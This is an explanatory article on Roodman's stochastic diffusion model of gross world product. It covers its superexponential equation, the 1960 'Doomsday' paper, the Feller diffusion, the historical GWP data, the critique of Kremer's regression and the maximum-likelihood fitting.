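# Stochastic diffusion models of gross world product and their forecasts of explosive growth

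## World output, accelerating growth and the problem of infinity

A stochastic diffusion model of gross world product (GWP) is an equation in which the size of the world economy changes continuously over time, partly by a systematic rule and partly at random. GWP is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such an equation to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and worked out what it implied for the future. David Roodman was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The paper is dated June 2020, and Roodman posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 with the original date and data.

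The GWP figures are in 1990 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation, and are adjusted for purchasing power, so that a bag of rice counts for about as much in a poor country as in a rich one. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. By 2019 GWP had reached $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much, or about fifteen and a half doublings in twelve thousand years.

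Those doublings came at uneven intervals. Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay fixed. Anything that grows by 1% a year, for example, doubles about every 70 years. If GWP had grown exponentially since 10,000 BCE, each doubling would have taken about 780 years. The latest one took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, while the earliest perhaps took millennia. This kind of growth, in which the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, is called superexponential.

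Most forecasts for this century predict that growth will slow rather than accelerate. Population growth is slowing, and countries such as China cannot keep catching up with richer ones forever, so Roodman takes growth of 2.5% a year or less as a reasonable conventional expectation. The model, by contrast, extrapolates from the long historical record alone.

### The deterministic equation

A short equation describes superexponential growth. Write y for output and t for time:

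dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that output gains per unit of time. The constant s sets the overall speed. B is the scale effect, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by y, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = s · y^B

If B is zero, the growth rate does not depend on the level of output, and output grows exponentially at the rate s. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. With B at 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate, an economy ten times as large has a growth rate about three and a half times as high.

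The equation has an exact solution. Starting from output y0 at time zero,

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket holds the clue to what follows. It starts at a positive number, y0^(−B), and falls in a straight line, losing s·B every year. Something that falls at a steady speed reaches zero on a definite date, and output is the bracket raised to a negative power, so when the bracket reaches zero output is infinite. The date is

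t_c = y0^(−B) / (s·B)

If output starts at 1, B is 1 and s is 0.01 per year, growth begins at only 1% a year and t_c is 1/0.01, or 100 years.

| Output at the start | Growth rate at the start | Years until it doubles | Years elapsed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 2% | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 4% | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 8 | 8% | 6.25 | 93.75 |
| 16 | 16% | 3.125 | 96.875 |

The first doubling takes 50 years, rather than the 70 it would take at a constant 1%, because growth speeds up along the way. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so the doubling times, 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, add up to 100 years. The first ten doublings take 99.9 years, and the infinitely many that remain fit into the last five weeks. An economy growing at a constant 1% would not quite triple in those 100 years. For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last.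 At B = 0.55, each takes about 68% as long, and the sum is still finite.

Growth can accelerate forever without exploding, meaning without output reaching infinity at a finite date. Roodman points to a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth rates rise with the logarithm of population and technology rather than with a power of them. Doubling times in such a system can shrink like 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, a series whose sum has no limit, so output never reaches infinity. Whether output explodes therefore depends on how steeply the growth rate rises with size.

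The explosive form fits history well. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, which spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion equally, exponential growth is a straight line, but the GWP series curves upward. If the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and counts the years left until a date near the middle of this century, the points lie close to a straight line for all twelve thousand years. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, extends that line forward. GWP reaches $500 trillion, ten times its 2007 level, ten years before the end date, and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. Nobody, including Roodman, thinks a finite planet can do this, and the projection breaks the laws of physics well before it reaches infinity. It is unclear how much to learn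 from an equation that describes the past so closely but cannot be true of the whole future.

### The doomsday paper of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, raised the puzzle for population in *Doomsday* (1960), before the GWP data were compiled. If people had no effect on one another, they reasoned, population would grow exponentially. Two populations that each grow by 2% would still grow by 2% when combined. Biologists who allowed for interaction had usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people.

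They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Its exponent corresponds to a B of almost exactly 1, as in the worked example, so each doubling should take half as long as the last. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that they chose the 13th as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

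The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. After that, they quickly became much too high. The formula gives about 17 billion people for the start of 2016, but the actual population did not reach 8 billion until 2022.

Friday, 13 November 2026 has now passed. World population was 8.30 billion in the middle of the year and is growing by 0.83% a year, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower count, 8.2 billion. At 0.83% a year, the population would take more than 80 years to double. Growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, only three years after the paper came out.

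The doubling times show the break most clearly. World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two and 47 years to grow from two billion to four, as the demographer Joseph Chamie recounts in IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). Under the 1960 formula each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth from four billion to eight should have taken about 23 years, but it took 48.

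Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but slightly unfair to the paper. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and its last part calls for roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026) argues from that discussion in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and was interested in how a society might regulate itself. The birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, mostly without deliberate control.

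This failure does not directly refute the same equation for GWP. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so GWP and population rose more or less together and the two long series are nearly one piece of evidence. Since then output per person has climbed, and Roodman observes that total output has slowed less than population has. However, the GWP equation, like the population equation, has no term for changes in behaviour such as falling birth rates, and the population equation failed to predict that change despite fitting two thousand years of data closely.

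### Randomness in continuous time

The ±5.5 years in the 1960 paper measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the curve. It does not include the chance that events make output depart from that curve. History is full of such events, including the fall of Rome, the Black Death, world wars and inventions that happened to come early. A smooth curve also gives only one future path, ending at one date, so it cannot give the probability that growth explodes by 2100 or that it never does.

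Such events matter more when the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. In the example economy, with 100 years to go, a plague that removes a tenth of output at the start delays the explosion by 11 years, and a windfall of a tenth brings it forward by 9. The same loss in year 90 delays it by only about one year. Under exponential growth a shock would shift only the level of output, but here it also changes the speed of all later growth. Roodman criticizes earlier statistical work, including a 1993 regression by the economist Michael Kremer, for adding a separate error to each observation and so missing this compounding.

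Roodman also wanted to soften the paradox. A stochastic model fitted to the data might make infinite output possible but not inevitable. This is plausible because knowledge and equipment decay unless people renew them. A long run of bad luck could leave an economy too small to offset the decay, and it would then shrink and never take off.

The mathematics starts from a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly tosses a coin and takes one pace forward for heads or one pace back for tails. The walker's average position is the starting point, but the typical distance from it grows with the square root of the number of tosses, reaching about 10 paces after 100 tosses. If the tosses come four times as often and each pace is half as long, the typical distance from the start after a minute stays the same, but the path gets finer. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small paces, the walk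 becomes the Wiener process, a continuous path that is jagged at every scale. Its next move does not depend on its past moves. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as far away after a century as after a year.

A diffusion adds an expected change, called the drift, to this wandering. At each instant, output changes by the drift plus a noise term, which is a tiny step of the Wiener process scaled up or down. In Roodman's model, the drift is the superexponential equation with an allowance for depreciation, and the size of the noise depends on the level of output. Because the model describes change at each instant, the changes can be compounded over an interval of any length. This suits a series whose first two observations are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

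Roodman compares the result to vapour from dry ice spreading across a stage. Nobody can predict where a given molecule will go, but the spread of the whole cloud is predictable. Likewise, each run of the model from the same starting point is one possible history, or rollout. In one rollout the wheel is invented a thousand years early, and in another it is never invented. The full set of rollouts gives the probability of any level of output at any date.

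Fitted to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a median explosion year of 2047. Its randomness was meant to make infinity avoidable, but under the fitted model the chance that output never explodes is about 10^(−69).

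## The equation for noisy accelerating growth

The equation that Roodman fits to GWP has four parameters, s, B, δ and σ:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, capitalized because it is now random. Over a very short time dt, output changes by dY and a Wiener process changes by dW, which has mean zero and variance dt. The two terms in the bracket make up the drift, and the term with dW is the noise.

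The first term is the superexponential equation from before, which Roodman interprets as reinvestment. The world puts part of its output into whatever makes it productive, such as knowledge, machines and people. When δ is negative, the second term represents depreciation, and the world loses a fixed percentage of its productive power each year. A positive δ would represent growth that comes from elsewhere and does not depend on the size of the economy.

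Without noise, depreciation creates a threshold level of output, (−δ/s)^(1/B), at which the growth rate s · Y^B + δ is zero. In the example economy, where B is 1, s is 0.01 and output starts at 1, depreciation of 0.5% a year puts the threshold at 0.5. The economy initially grows at only 0.5% a year, and it explodes after 139 years instead of 100. If it started at 0.4, it would shrink, by 0.1% a year at first and eventually by almost 0.5%, and never recover. With noise, the economy can explode or decline from any starting point.

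All this assumes that B is positive, but it can also be zero or negative. If B is zero, growth is exponential, at the rate s + δ. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. With B at −1 and no depreciation, output rises by the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage. With depreciation, a negative B makes the threshold a stable resting point, so smaller economies grow towards it and larger ones shrink back to it. Fitting the equation to data can therefore produce acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on which B fits best.

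The factor √(Y · Y^(1+B)) in the noise term equals Y^(1+B/2), the geometric mean of the two powers of Y in the drift. Dividing the noise term by Y gives its effect on the percentage growth rate, which has a variance of σ² · Y^B per year. If σ is 0.05 in the example economy, growth at an output of 1 runs at 1% a year with a typical deviation of 5 percentage points. At an output of 4, growth is 4% with a deviation of 10 points, and at 16 it is 16% with a deviation of 20 points. Volatility therefore rises with output, but more slowly than the growth rate does.

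With this noise term, a larger economy is more volatile per year but takes fewer years to double, and the two effects cancel. Ignoring depreciation, every doubling therefore comes with the same amount of randomness, whether it takes millennia or 19 years. That is a reasonable assumption for an accelerating process, but Roodman chose the term for a more practical reason. It uses the only power of Y that turns the equation into one mathematicians had already solved.

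### The change of variable

To fit the model, Roodman needs the probability of each observation given the one before it. For most random equations the only way to get such a probability is to simulate a large number of paths, and to do so again for every set of parameter values under trial. Roodman avoids this by working with a different variable,

X = Y^(−B)

X is the bracketed term in the solution of the deterministic equation. There it falls linearly over time, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. When B is 1, X is 1/Y, so an output of 100 corresponds to an X of 0.01.

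If Y moved smoothly, the change in X would be the change in Y times the slope of X with respect to Y, which is −B · Y^(−B−1). Multiplying each term of the equation by that slope gives:

- reinvestment: −B · Y^(−B−1) × s · Y^(1+B) dt = −B · s dt
- depreciation: −B · Y^(−B−1) × δ · Y dt = −B · δ · X dt
- noise: −B · Y^(−B−1) × σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW = −B · σ · √X dW

The equation no longer contains powers of Y. Reinvestment lowers X at a constant speed, as in the deterministic case, and the noise now depends on the square root of X.

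But Y does not move smoothly, and this adds a term. In the example economy, a plague that removes a tenth of output at the start raises X from 1 to 1.111, while a windfall that adds a tenth lowers it to 0.909. The average of the two is 1.01. Because the graph of X against Y is curved, ups and downs that cancel in Y raise X slightly on average.

On a smooth path this effect vanishes over short times, since a change proportional to dt has a square proportional to dt², which is negligible. A Wiener process moves by about √dt, so its squared steps add up at the rate dt and never become negligible. Itô's rule, named after the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, accounts for this by adding half the curvature times the squared change in Y. The curvature (the second derivative) is B(B+1) · Y^(−B−2), and the squared change is σ² · Y^(2+B) dt. The powers of Y cancel again:

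½ × B(B+1) · Y^(−B−2) × σ² · Y^(2+B) dt = ½ · σ² · B(B+1) dt

The extra term is a constant, and when B is positive it pushes X up, away from infinite output. Putting everything together gives

dX = (b · X + c) dt + √(2a · X) dW

where

- a = σ² · B² / 2
- b = −B · δ
- c = −B · s + σ² · B(B+1) / 2

The minus sign in front of the noise has dropped out, because a Wiener process is equally likely to step up or down.

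This is the Feller diffusion, which the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951. Since 1985, economists have used a version of it, the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, for interest rates. Feller's solution gives the distribution of X after any interval as a sum of gamma distributions, a standard family of curves for positive quantities. Converting X back to Y gives the distribution of output without simulation.

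The link to Feller's equation also shows that the GWP equation has a solution. The usual theorems guarantee exactly one solution if the equation's terms never get steeper than some fixed limit, but a term such as Y² eventually becomes steeper than any limit. The Feller diffusion breaks the same condition, because the square root of X becomes infinitely steep near zero. But Yamada and Watanabe proved in 1971 that equations of this type have exactly one solution, at least until X reaches zero, where its behavior must be chosen separately.

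### What happens at infinity

As X approaches zero, the noise and the term b · X both vanish, leaving only c. If c is negative, it pushes X to zero, and X cannot leave. If c is positive, it pushes X back up, so a path that reaches zero may be able to leave.

A path that reaches an absorbing boundary stays there, while one that reaches a reflecting boundary leaves immediately. In the GWP model, with B positive, absorption at X = 0 means that output becomes infinite and stays infinite. Reflection is harder to imagine as history, since output would become infinite and then be finite again an instant later. Roodman suggests thinking of reflection in terms of probability, with all of the probability on finite levels of output at any given date and zero chance of a permanent explosion.

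Roodman also interprets absorption at zero as the permanent collapse of a civilisation and reflection as its recovery. This interpretation fits models with a negative B, where X rises and falls with Y and X = 0 means no output. When B is positive, as in the GWP model, zero output corresponds to an infinite X, which a Feller diffusion never reaches in finite time. A failing economy in that model therefore shrinks indefinitely without reaching zero output.

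Which kinds of boundary are possible depends on a single number, ν = c/a − 1. Substituting for a and c gives

ν = (1 − 2s/σ²) / B

so for a given positive B, it comes down to the strength of reinvestment relative to the noise.

| ν | Reinvestment s, for positive B | Can output reach infinity? | Possible behaviour there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | at most σ²/2 | No | None, since no path arrives |
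| Between −1 and 0 | between σ²/2 and (1+B) · σ²/2 | Yes | Absorbing, reflecting or something in between |
| −1 or less | at least (1+B) · σ²/2 | Yes | Absorbing only |

The top row shows that enough noise can prevent the explosion. A gain of 14% followed by a loss of 14% leaves an economy 2% smaller, so swings of that size reduce growth by about 1% per year, which cancels all of the example economy's initial growth. As output rises, both the growth rate and the loss from swings increase in proportion to Y^B, so if the loss cancels growth when the economy is small, it still does when the economy is large. If σ were above about 0.14, output in the example would never reach infinity.

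In finance, the same dividing line is called the Feller condition. When it holds, a Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process that starts above zero never touches zero (*Optimal Starting-Stopping and Switching of a CIR Process with Fixed Costs*, 2014). This property is often convenient for modeling interest rates, and in a model of GWP it would remove the paradox of infinite output.

In the middle row, the equation does not determine what happens at the boundary, and Feller showed that it has infinitely many solutions. In some of them the boundary is sticky, meaning that a path returns to it so often that it spends a positive total time there, although no single visit has any duration. Peskir and Roodman (2023), in *Sticky Feller diffusions*, derived an exact formula for this case, with absorption and instant reflection as its two extremes. Roodman's paper mentions a further variant in which a path may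 also end permanently while at the boundary.

None of this matters for GWP. The preferred fit puts ν at about −24, well within the bottom row's range, where a path that reaches infinity has to stay there. (The paper says that sticky boundaries are irrelevant because ν lies outside the range from 0 to 1, but that is the range for c/a. The range for ν is −1 to 0, and the conclusion is the same.) Roodman estimated both reflecting and absorbing versions and reported the better fit, which was the absorbing version for every series.

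In the example economy, with σ at 0.05 and no depreciation, ν is −7. The boundary is absorbing and every rollout eventually explodes, but the dates vary widely. One in twenty explodes within 68 years, half within 120 years, and one in twenty takes more than 240 years. The median is later than the deterministic date of 100 years mainly because Itô's extra term slows the average fall of X from 0.01 to 0.0075 a year.

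Only depreciation allows some economies to avoid explosion. It has the same mathematical effect as a clock that gradually slows down. Dividing X by a quantity that grows at the rate b removes the depreciation term from the equation, as long as time is measured on a clock that slows at the same rate. When b is positive, this clock never reaches 1/b. In the example, depreciation of 0.5% a year makes b equal to 0.005, so the clock never reaches 200 years. A rollout that would have exploded after 100 years without depreciation now explodes when the clock shows 100, which is after 139 years of real time. About 11% of rollouts would have needed more than 200 years, so they never explode.

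### Exponential growth inside the same family

A good test of whether growth accelerates needs a comparison model in which it does not, ideally one that is otherwise identical. The equation contains two candidates for this model.

Setting B to zero gives

dY = (s + δ) · Y dt + σ · Y dW

This is geometric Brownian motion, the standard starting point for modelling share prices. Percentage changes have the same average and spread at every level. The change of variable fails here because Y to the power of zero is always 1, but geometric Brownian motion is still the limit of the GWP model as B approaches zero.

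Setting s to zero instead gives

dY = δ · Y dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW

which is the constant-elasticity-of-variance model that the financial economist John Cox proposed in 1975. Expected growth is exponential at the rate δ, but B still allows the volatility to change with size. Cox kept B between −2 and 0, so that a share becomes less volatile in percentage terms as its price rises. A price that hits zero then stays there, like that of a bankrupt company.

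Roodman uses the second restriction, s = 0, to test for exponential growth. It removes the link between the size of the economy and its expected growth rate, but leaves the data, the estimation method and the form of the noise unchanged. If growth had been exponential, the restricted model would fit GWP almost as well as the full model, but it fits much worse.

However, the test only compares endless acceleration with no acceleration. With s, B and δ constant, the expected growth rate either rises with output forever, stays level or falls. The model can't represent a growth rate that rises for ten thousand years and then levels off, or the gentler acceleration of Lee's 1988 model, in which output never becomes infinite. Rejecting constant growth is therefore good evidence that growth has sped up in the past, but much weaker evidence for the kind of acceleration that ends in an explosion.

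### The price of a solvable equation

To reach the Feller diffusion, B has to appear in both the drift and the noise. A single estimate of B therefore determines both how much faster a larger economy grows and how much more its growth varies. With B at 0.55, an economy ten times as large grows faster and is 1.9 times as volatile in percentage terms. Roodman acknowledges that this inflexibility may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

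Economics gives no strong reason to expect volatility to rise in this way. A larger world economy is spread over more harvests, countries and industries, which should make total output steadier because a bad year in one place can coincide with a good year in another. Trade and travel have the opposite effect because they let wars, epidemics and banking crises spread. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, but the equation requires volatility to rise with size whenever growth accelerates with size.

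Other noise terms were available. Diffusions that reach infinity at a random date already existed in finance, where Sornette and Andersen, in *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles* (2002), used one to describe share prices before a crash. In their account, rising prices attract buyers who follow the crowd, and the buying makes prices rise faster. *"Speculative Influence Network" during financial bubbles* (2015) describes their model as the first attempt at a superexponential bubble with a random end date. Leaving out crashes and a constant that sets the scale, the price P follows

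dP = (μ · P^m + ½ · m · σ² · P^(2m−1)) dt + σ · P^m dW

The exponent m corresponds to 1 + B in Roodman's notation, so the first term is the same superexponential growth, but there is no depreciation. The noise grows as Y^(1+B), faster than Roodman's Y^(1+B/2). The second drift term is included for convenience, because it exactly cancels the extra term that Itô's rule produces under the change of variable. X is then an ordinary random walk with constant downward drift and constant noise, which is even simpler than a Feller diffusion. The price reaches infinity when the walk first hits zero.

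| Noise in output | Percentage volatility of an economy ten times as large, with B at 0.55 | Noise in X |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Y | The same | Proportional to X |
| Proportional to Y^(1+B/2) (Roodman) | 1.9 times as high | Proportional to √X |
| Proportional to Y^(1+B) (Sornette and Andersen) | 3.5 times as high | Constant |

The first row would let growth accelerate while percentage volatility stays constant, which may be the most natural assumption for an economy. But it does not lead to the Feller diffusion, so the ready-made formulas do not apply.

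The choice of noise matters most close to the explosion. In the example economy, with σ at 0.05 and no depreciation, Roodman's noise gives an average wait of 133 years with a standard deviation of 60. Once X has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the average wait is 13 years with a standard deviation of 6, so the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the time left. With Sornette and Andersen's noise, the average wait falls from 100 years to 10 over the same change in X, but the standard deviation falls only from 50 years to 16, so the end of their bubble is still unpredictable when it is near.

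Sornette and Andersen tested their equation on about two years of prices before the Hong Kong crash of early 1994 and the Nasdaq crash of April 2000. They converted each price series into X and checked whether the result looked like a random walk with normally distributed steps. For Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, the confidence level for a normal distribution was 11% for the raw price changes and 96% after the conversion. For the Nasdaq, it rose from 73% to 86%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits, because they chose its parameters to make the steps look as normal as possible. The exponents they found correspond to a B of 0.4 for Hong Kong and 0.5 for the Nasdaq. These values are surprisingly close to Roodman's 0.55 for GWP, although there is no obvious reason why share prices over two years and GWP over twelve thousand years should have similar exponents.

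The two models differ most in what happens as their variables approach infinity. Sornette and Andersen added a random crash to their equation. Its probability rises in proportion to the expected return, so investors who stay in the market gain nothing on average from the bubble. As the price approaches infinity, so does the risk of a crash, and one is certain to happen before the price gets there. Roodman's equation has no such crash. Its only brake is depreciation, which takes the same percentage however large the economy is and so matters less as growth speeds up.

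## The historical series and how the model is fitted to it

Roodman fits the equation to 36 estimates of GWP, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, to find values for s, B, δ and σ. Each estimate is a figure for world population multiplied by a figure for output per person. Twenty-one of the 36 are for dates before 1500, when no country measured its output and few counted their people, so much of the evidence for accelerating growth consists of modern scholars' guesses.

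### Population and income

Population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The series then uses Maddison's population figures from 1500 to 2010 and United Nations figures from 2011. Output per person in 1 CE, in 1000 and from 1500 onwards also comes from Maddison, with some later revisions for Western Europe. Growth rates from the International Monetary Fund extend the series to 2019. Roodman assumes that output per person in 10,000 BCE was at bare subsistence, $400 a year.

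Many dates before 1500 have a population figure but no income figure. Roodman fills these gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grew from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467, so under this assumption income rose 2.9% with each doubling of population. This gives an income of $421 in 3000 BCE, when the population was 14 million.

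| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP (billions) | Uncertainty | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.60 | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | ±46% | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | ±31% | 0.84 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | ±13% | 0.97 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | ±3% | 1.00 |
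| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | ±1% | 1.00 |

From 10,000 BCE to 1820, population grew 260-fold while output per person did not double, so Roodman's method of filling in incomes has only a small effect on the GWP series. But the method misses the rise in average income that historians think followed the Black Death in Europe, because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, income instead falls with population, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

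The economist J. Bradford De Long compiled an earlier GWP series in 1998. He inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejects both steps. The relationship comes from a period when the world was escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for earlier millennia. The multiplier covers only growth since 1800, but goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

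The population figures are the weaker part of the series. McEvedy and Jones admitted this in a passage that Roodman quotes, writing that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries little more than guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to their origin and ended up at a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Roodman uses the same figures for those millennia. Some later figures are suspiciously round. The series has GWP at exactly $88.0 billion in 200,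 400 and 500 CE, because the atlas puts the population at 190 million on all three dates.

### The choice of observations and weights

Roodman also has estimates for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, based on population figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. More recent figures are not clearly better. For example, a 1984 article gives a population of half a million, but Roodman found that the area and population density in the article multiply to 9.65 million.

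The preferred fit leaves out all three early estimates. Roodman's reasons are that the figures are especially conjectural and that language, which appeared some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, probably changed how growth works. Before language, a new way of making an axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventor. But the estimate for 25,000 BCE falls after language appeared, so the only reason to drop that one is its uncertainty.

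The remaining early figures stay in the fit but count for less. The uncertainty column in the table comes from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on. Its compilers give margins for a few dates, and Roodman draws straight lines between them. Writing h for the margin as a fraction, each observation gets the weight

1 / (1 + 2h²)

so the oldest figures count a third as much as modern ones. The formula has a rough justification. Suppose that the true change in output between two dates has a random part with variance V, and that each of the two estimates is off by a typical amount h · Y. If the two errors are independent, the measured change has a variance of about V + 2h²Y². Dividing the squared error of a prediction by this larger variance instead of V is the same as multiplying it by 1/(1 + 2h²Y²/V). Roodman then uses Y² as a stand-in for V, and the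 formula follows.

Using Y² in place of V gives the old figures more weight than V itself would. In the preferred fit, the random part of the change between 1 CE and 200 CE has a standard deviation of about a quarter of output, so V is nearer to Y²/17 than to Y². With h at 0.69, the weight for 200 CE would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.51. But the errors in neighbouring centuries are surely not independent. They come from the same atlas and probably run in the same direction, in which case they partly cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. HYDE's compilers also do not say how confident they are in their margins. The right weight could lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.51, and the formula is best seen as a judgement that old figures deserve somewhat less influence.

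After 1950 there is a figure for every year, but the preferred fit uses only every tenth year from 1950 to 2010, plus 2019. If the model were exactly right, this choice would hardly matter, because the model assigns the correct probability to a change over any interval, and using all 69 annual steps would not give them too much weight. But the model assumes that the next change in output depends only on its current level, and annual figures probably violate this assumption. Output falls below its trend in a recession and returns in the recovery, so growth tends to be faster after years when output is below trend and slower after years when it is above. Since annual figures exist only for the period when output was largest, using them all could make the estimated scale effect too weak.

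### Kremer's regression

Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a curve through the data by methods they did not describe precisely. The exception was Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, who took 38 estimates of world population going back a million years, calculated the average growth rate over each of the 37 intervals between them, and looked for the formula that best predicted it from the population at the interval's start:

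growth rate = constant + K · p^B + error

Nonlinear least squares finds the values of the constant, K and B that minimize the sum of squared errors. Kremer gave long intervals more weight, since an average over a thousand years should be steadier than one over ten. The resulting estimate of B was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Ending the data in 1960, before birth rates fell, raised the estimate to 1.22. Without the weights, the estimates were 1.43 for the full series and 0.91 for the series ending in 1960. Kremer advised treating all these estimates with caution.

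The trouble is that the formula adds one fresh error to each interval, whatever its length. Suppose it holds for five-year intervals. Leaving out the constant and letting s be growth per five years at an output of 1,

y5 = y0 · (1 + s · y0^B + ε1)

where ε1 is the error. The next five years follow the same rule, starting from y5 and with a new error ε2. Substituting for y5 gives output after ten years:

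y10 = y0 · (1 + s · y0^B + ε1) · (1 + s · [y0 · (1 + s · y0^B + ε1)]^B + ε2)

The first error now appears twice. It changes output directly and, through the power of B, it also changes the growth rate for the next five years. But for a ten-year interval the regression assumes

y10 = y0 · (1 + 2s · y0^B + ε)

with a single error that does neither of these things separately. The two formulas for y10 cannot both be right, yet Kremer's data contain intervals of ten years, fifty years and many thousands, and the regression applies the same simple formula to each.

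The conflict is slight over ten years but large over 80. The example economy grows by 5% in its first five years. A windfall of 0.1 during those years leaves output 0.111 higher after ten years, and a loss of 0.1 leaves it 0.110 lower. If the economy starts with 10% more output, its output after 80 years is 83% higher than it would otherwise have been, but if it starts with 10% less, its output is only 36% lower. The effects of symmetric shocks thus become lopsided over time, and very high outcomes become much more likely than a regression with symmetric errors allows.

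One of Kremer's checks shows how interval length affects the estimates. With B fixed at 1, the coefficient on population is 0.54 for the data since 200 BCE, but 1.11 when he keeps only figures about 200 years apart. Kremer expected this, because growth speeds up within a long interval, so the average rate exceeds the rate at the start. He concedes in footnotes that a shock in one period affects growth in the next, and that an explicitly random model, which Roodman set out to build, would be more complicated still.

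### The likelihood

In a diffusion, the probability of moving from one level of output to another over 200 years accounts for every path output could take in between. Maximum likelihood uses these probabilities to score each set of parameter values by how probable that set makes the observed history.

From 1 CE to 200 CE, for example, output rose from $78.4 billion to $88.0 billion. Scoring this step with the parameters of the preferred fit means first converting both figures to X = Y^(−B), where Y is output in billions of dollars. X falls from 0.0902 to 0.0846. Based on the drift, it should have fallen to about 0.076 over the 199 years, which corresponds to an output of $107 billion, give or take about a quarter. Growth was slower than the model predicted, but not strikingly so, since about a fifth of the predicted distribution lies below $88.0 billion.

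Feller's solution gives the exact density. It takes the starting and final values of X in rescaled form,

λ = X0 / (a · t̃)

x = e^(−bt) · Xt / (a · t̃)

where t̃ = (1 − e^(−bt)) / b is the time elapsed on the slowing clock that removes depreciation from the equation. Here t̃ is 198.6 years instead of 199, λ is about 143 and x about 134. With an absorbing boundary, the density of x is an infinite sum,

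f(x) = Σ g(λ; m − ν + 1) · g(x; m + 1), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

in which g(z; α) = e^(−z) · z^(α−1) / Γ(α) is the gamma density and Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The terms rise to a peak and then die away, so a computer only has to add up those near the peak, although in difficult cases that can mean several million of them.

Converting back from x to dollars gives a density of about 0.014 per $1 billion, so under the model, output in 200 CE had about a 1.4% chance of falling within a given $1 billion band around $88 billion. The natural logarithm of 0.014 is −4.3, and multiplying it by the observation's weight of 0.51 gives a score of −2.2.

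The 36 estimates contain 35 such steps, so the preferred fit has 35 observations. The figure for 10,000 BCE has no predecessor and serves only as a starting point. Probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total for that set of parameters is the sum of the 35 weighted scores. The computer then changes the parameters and rescores the whole history until no change improves the total.

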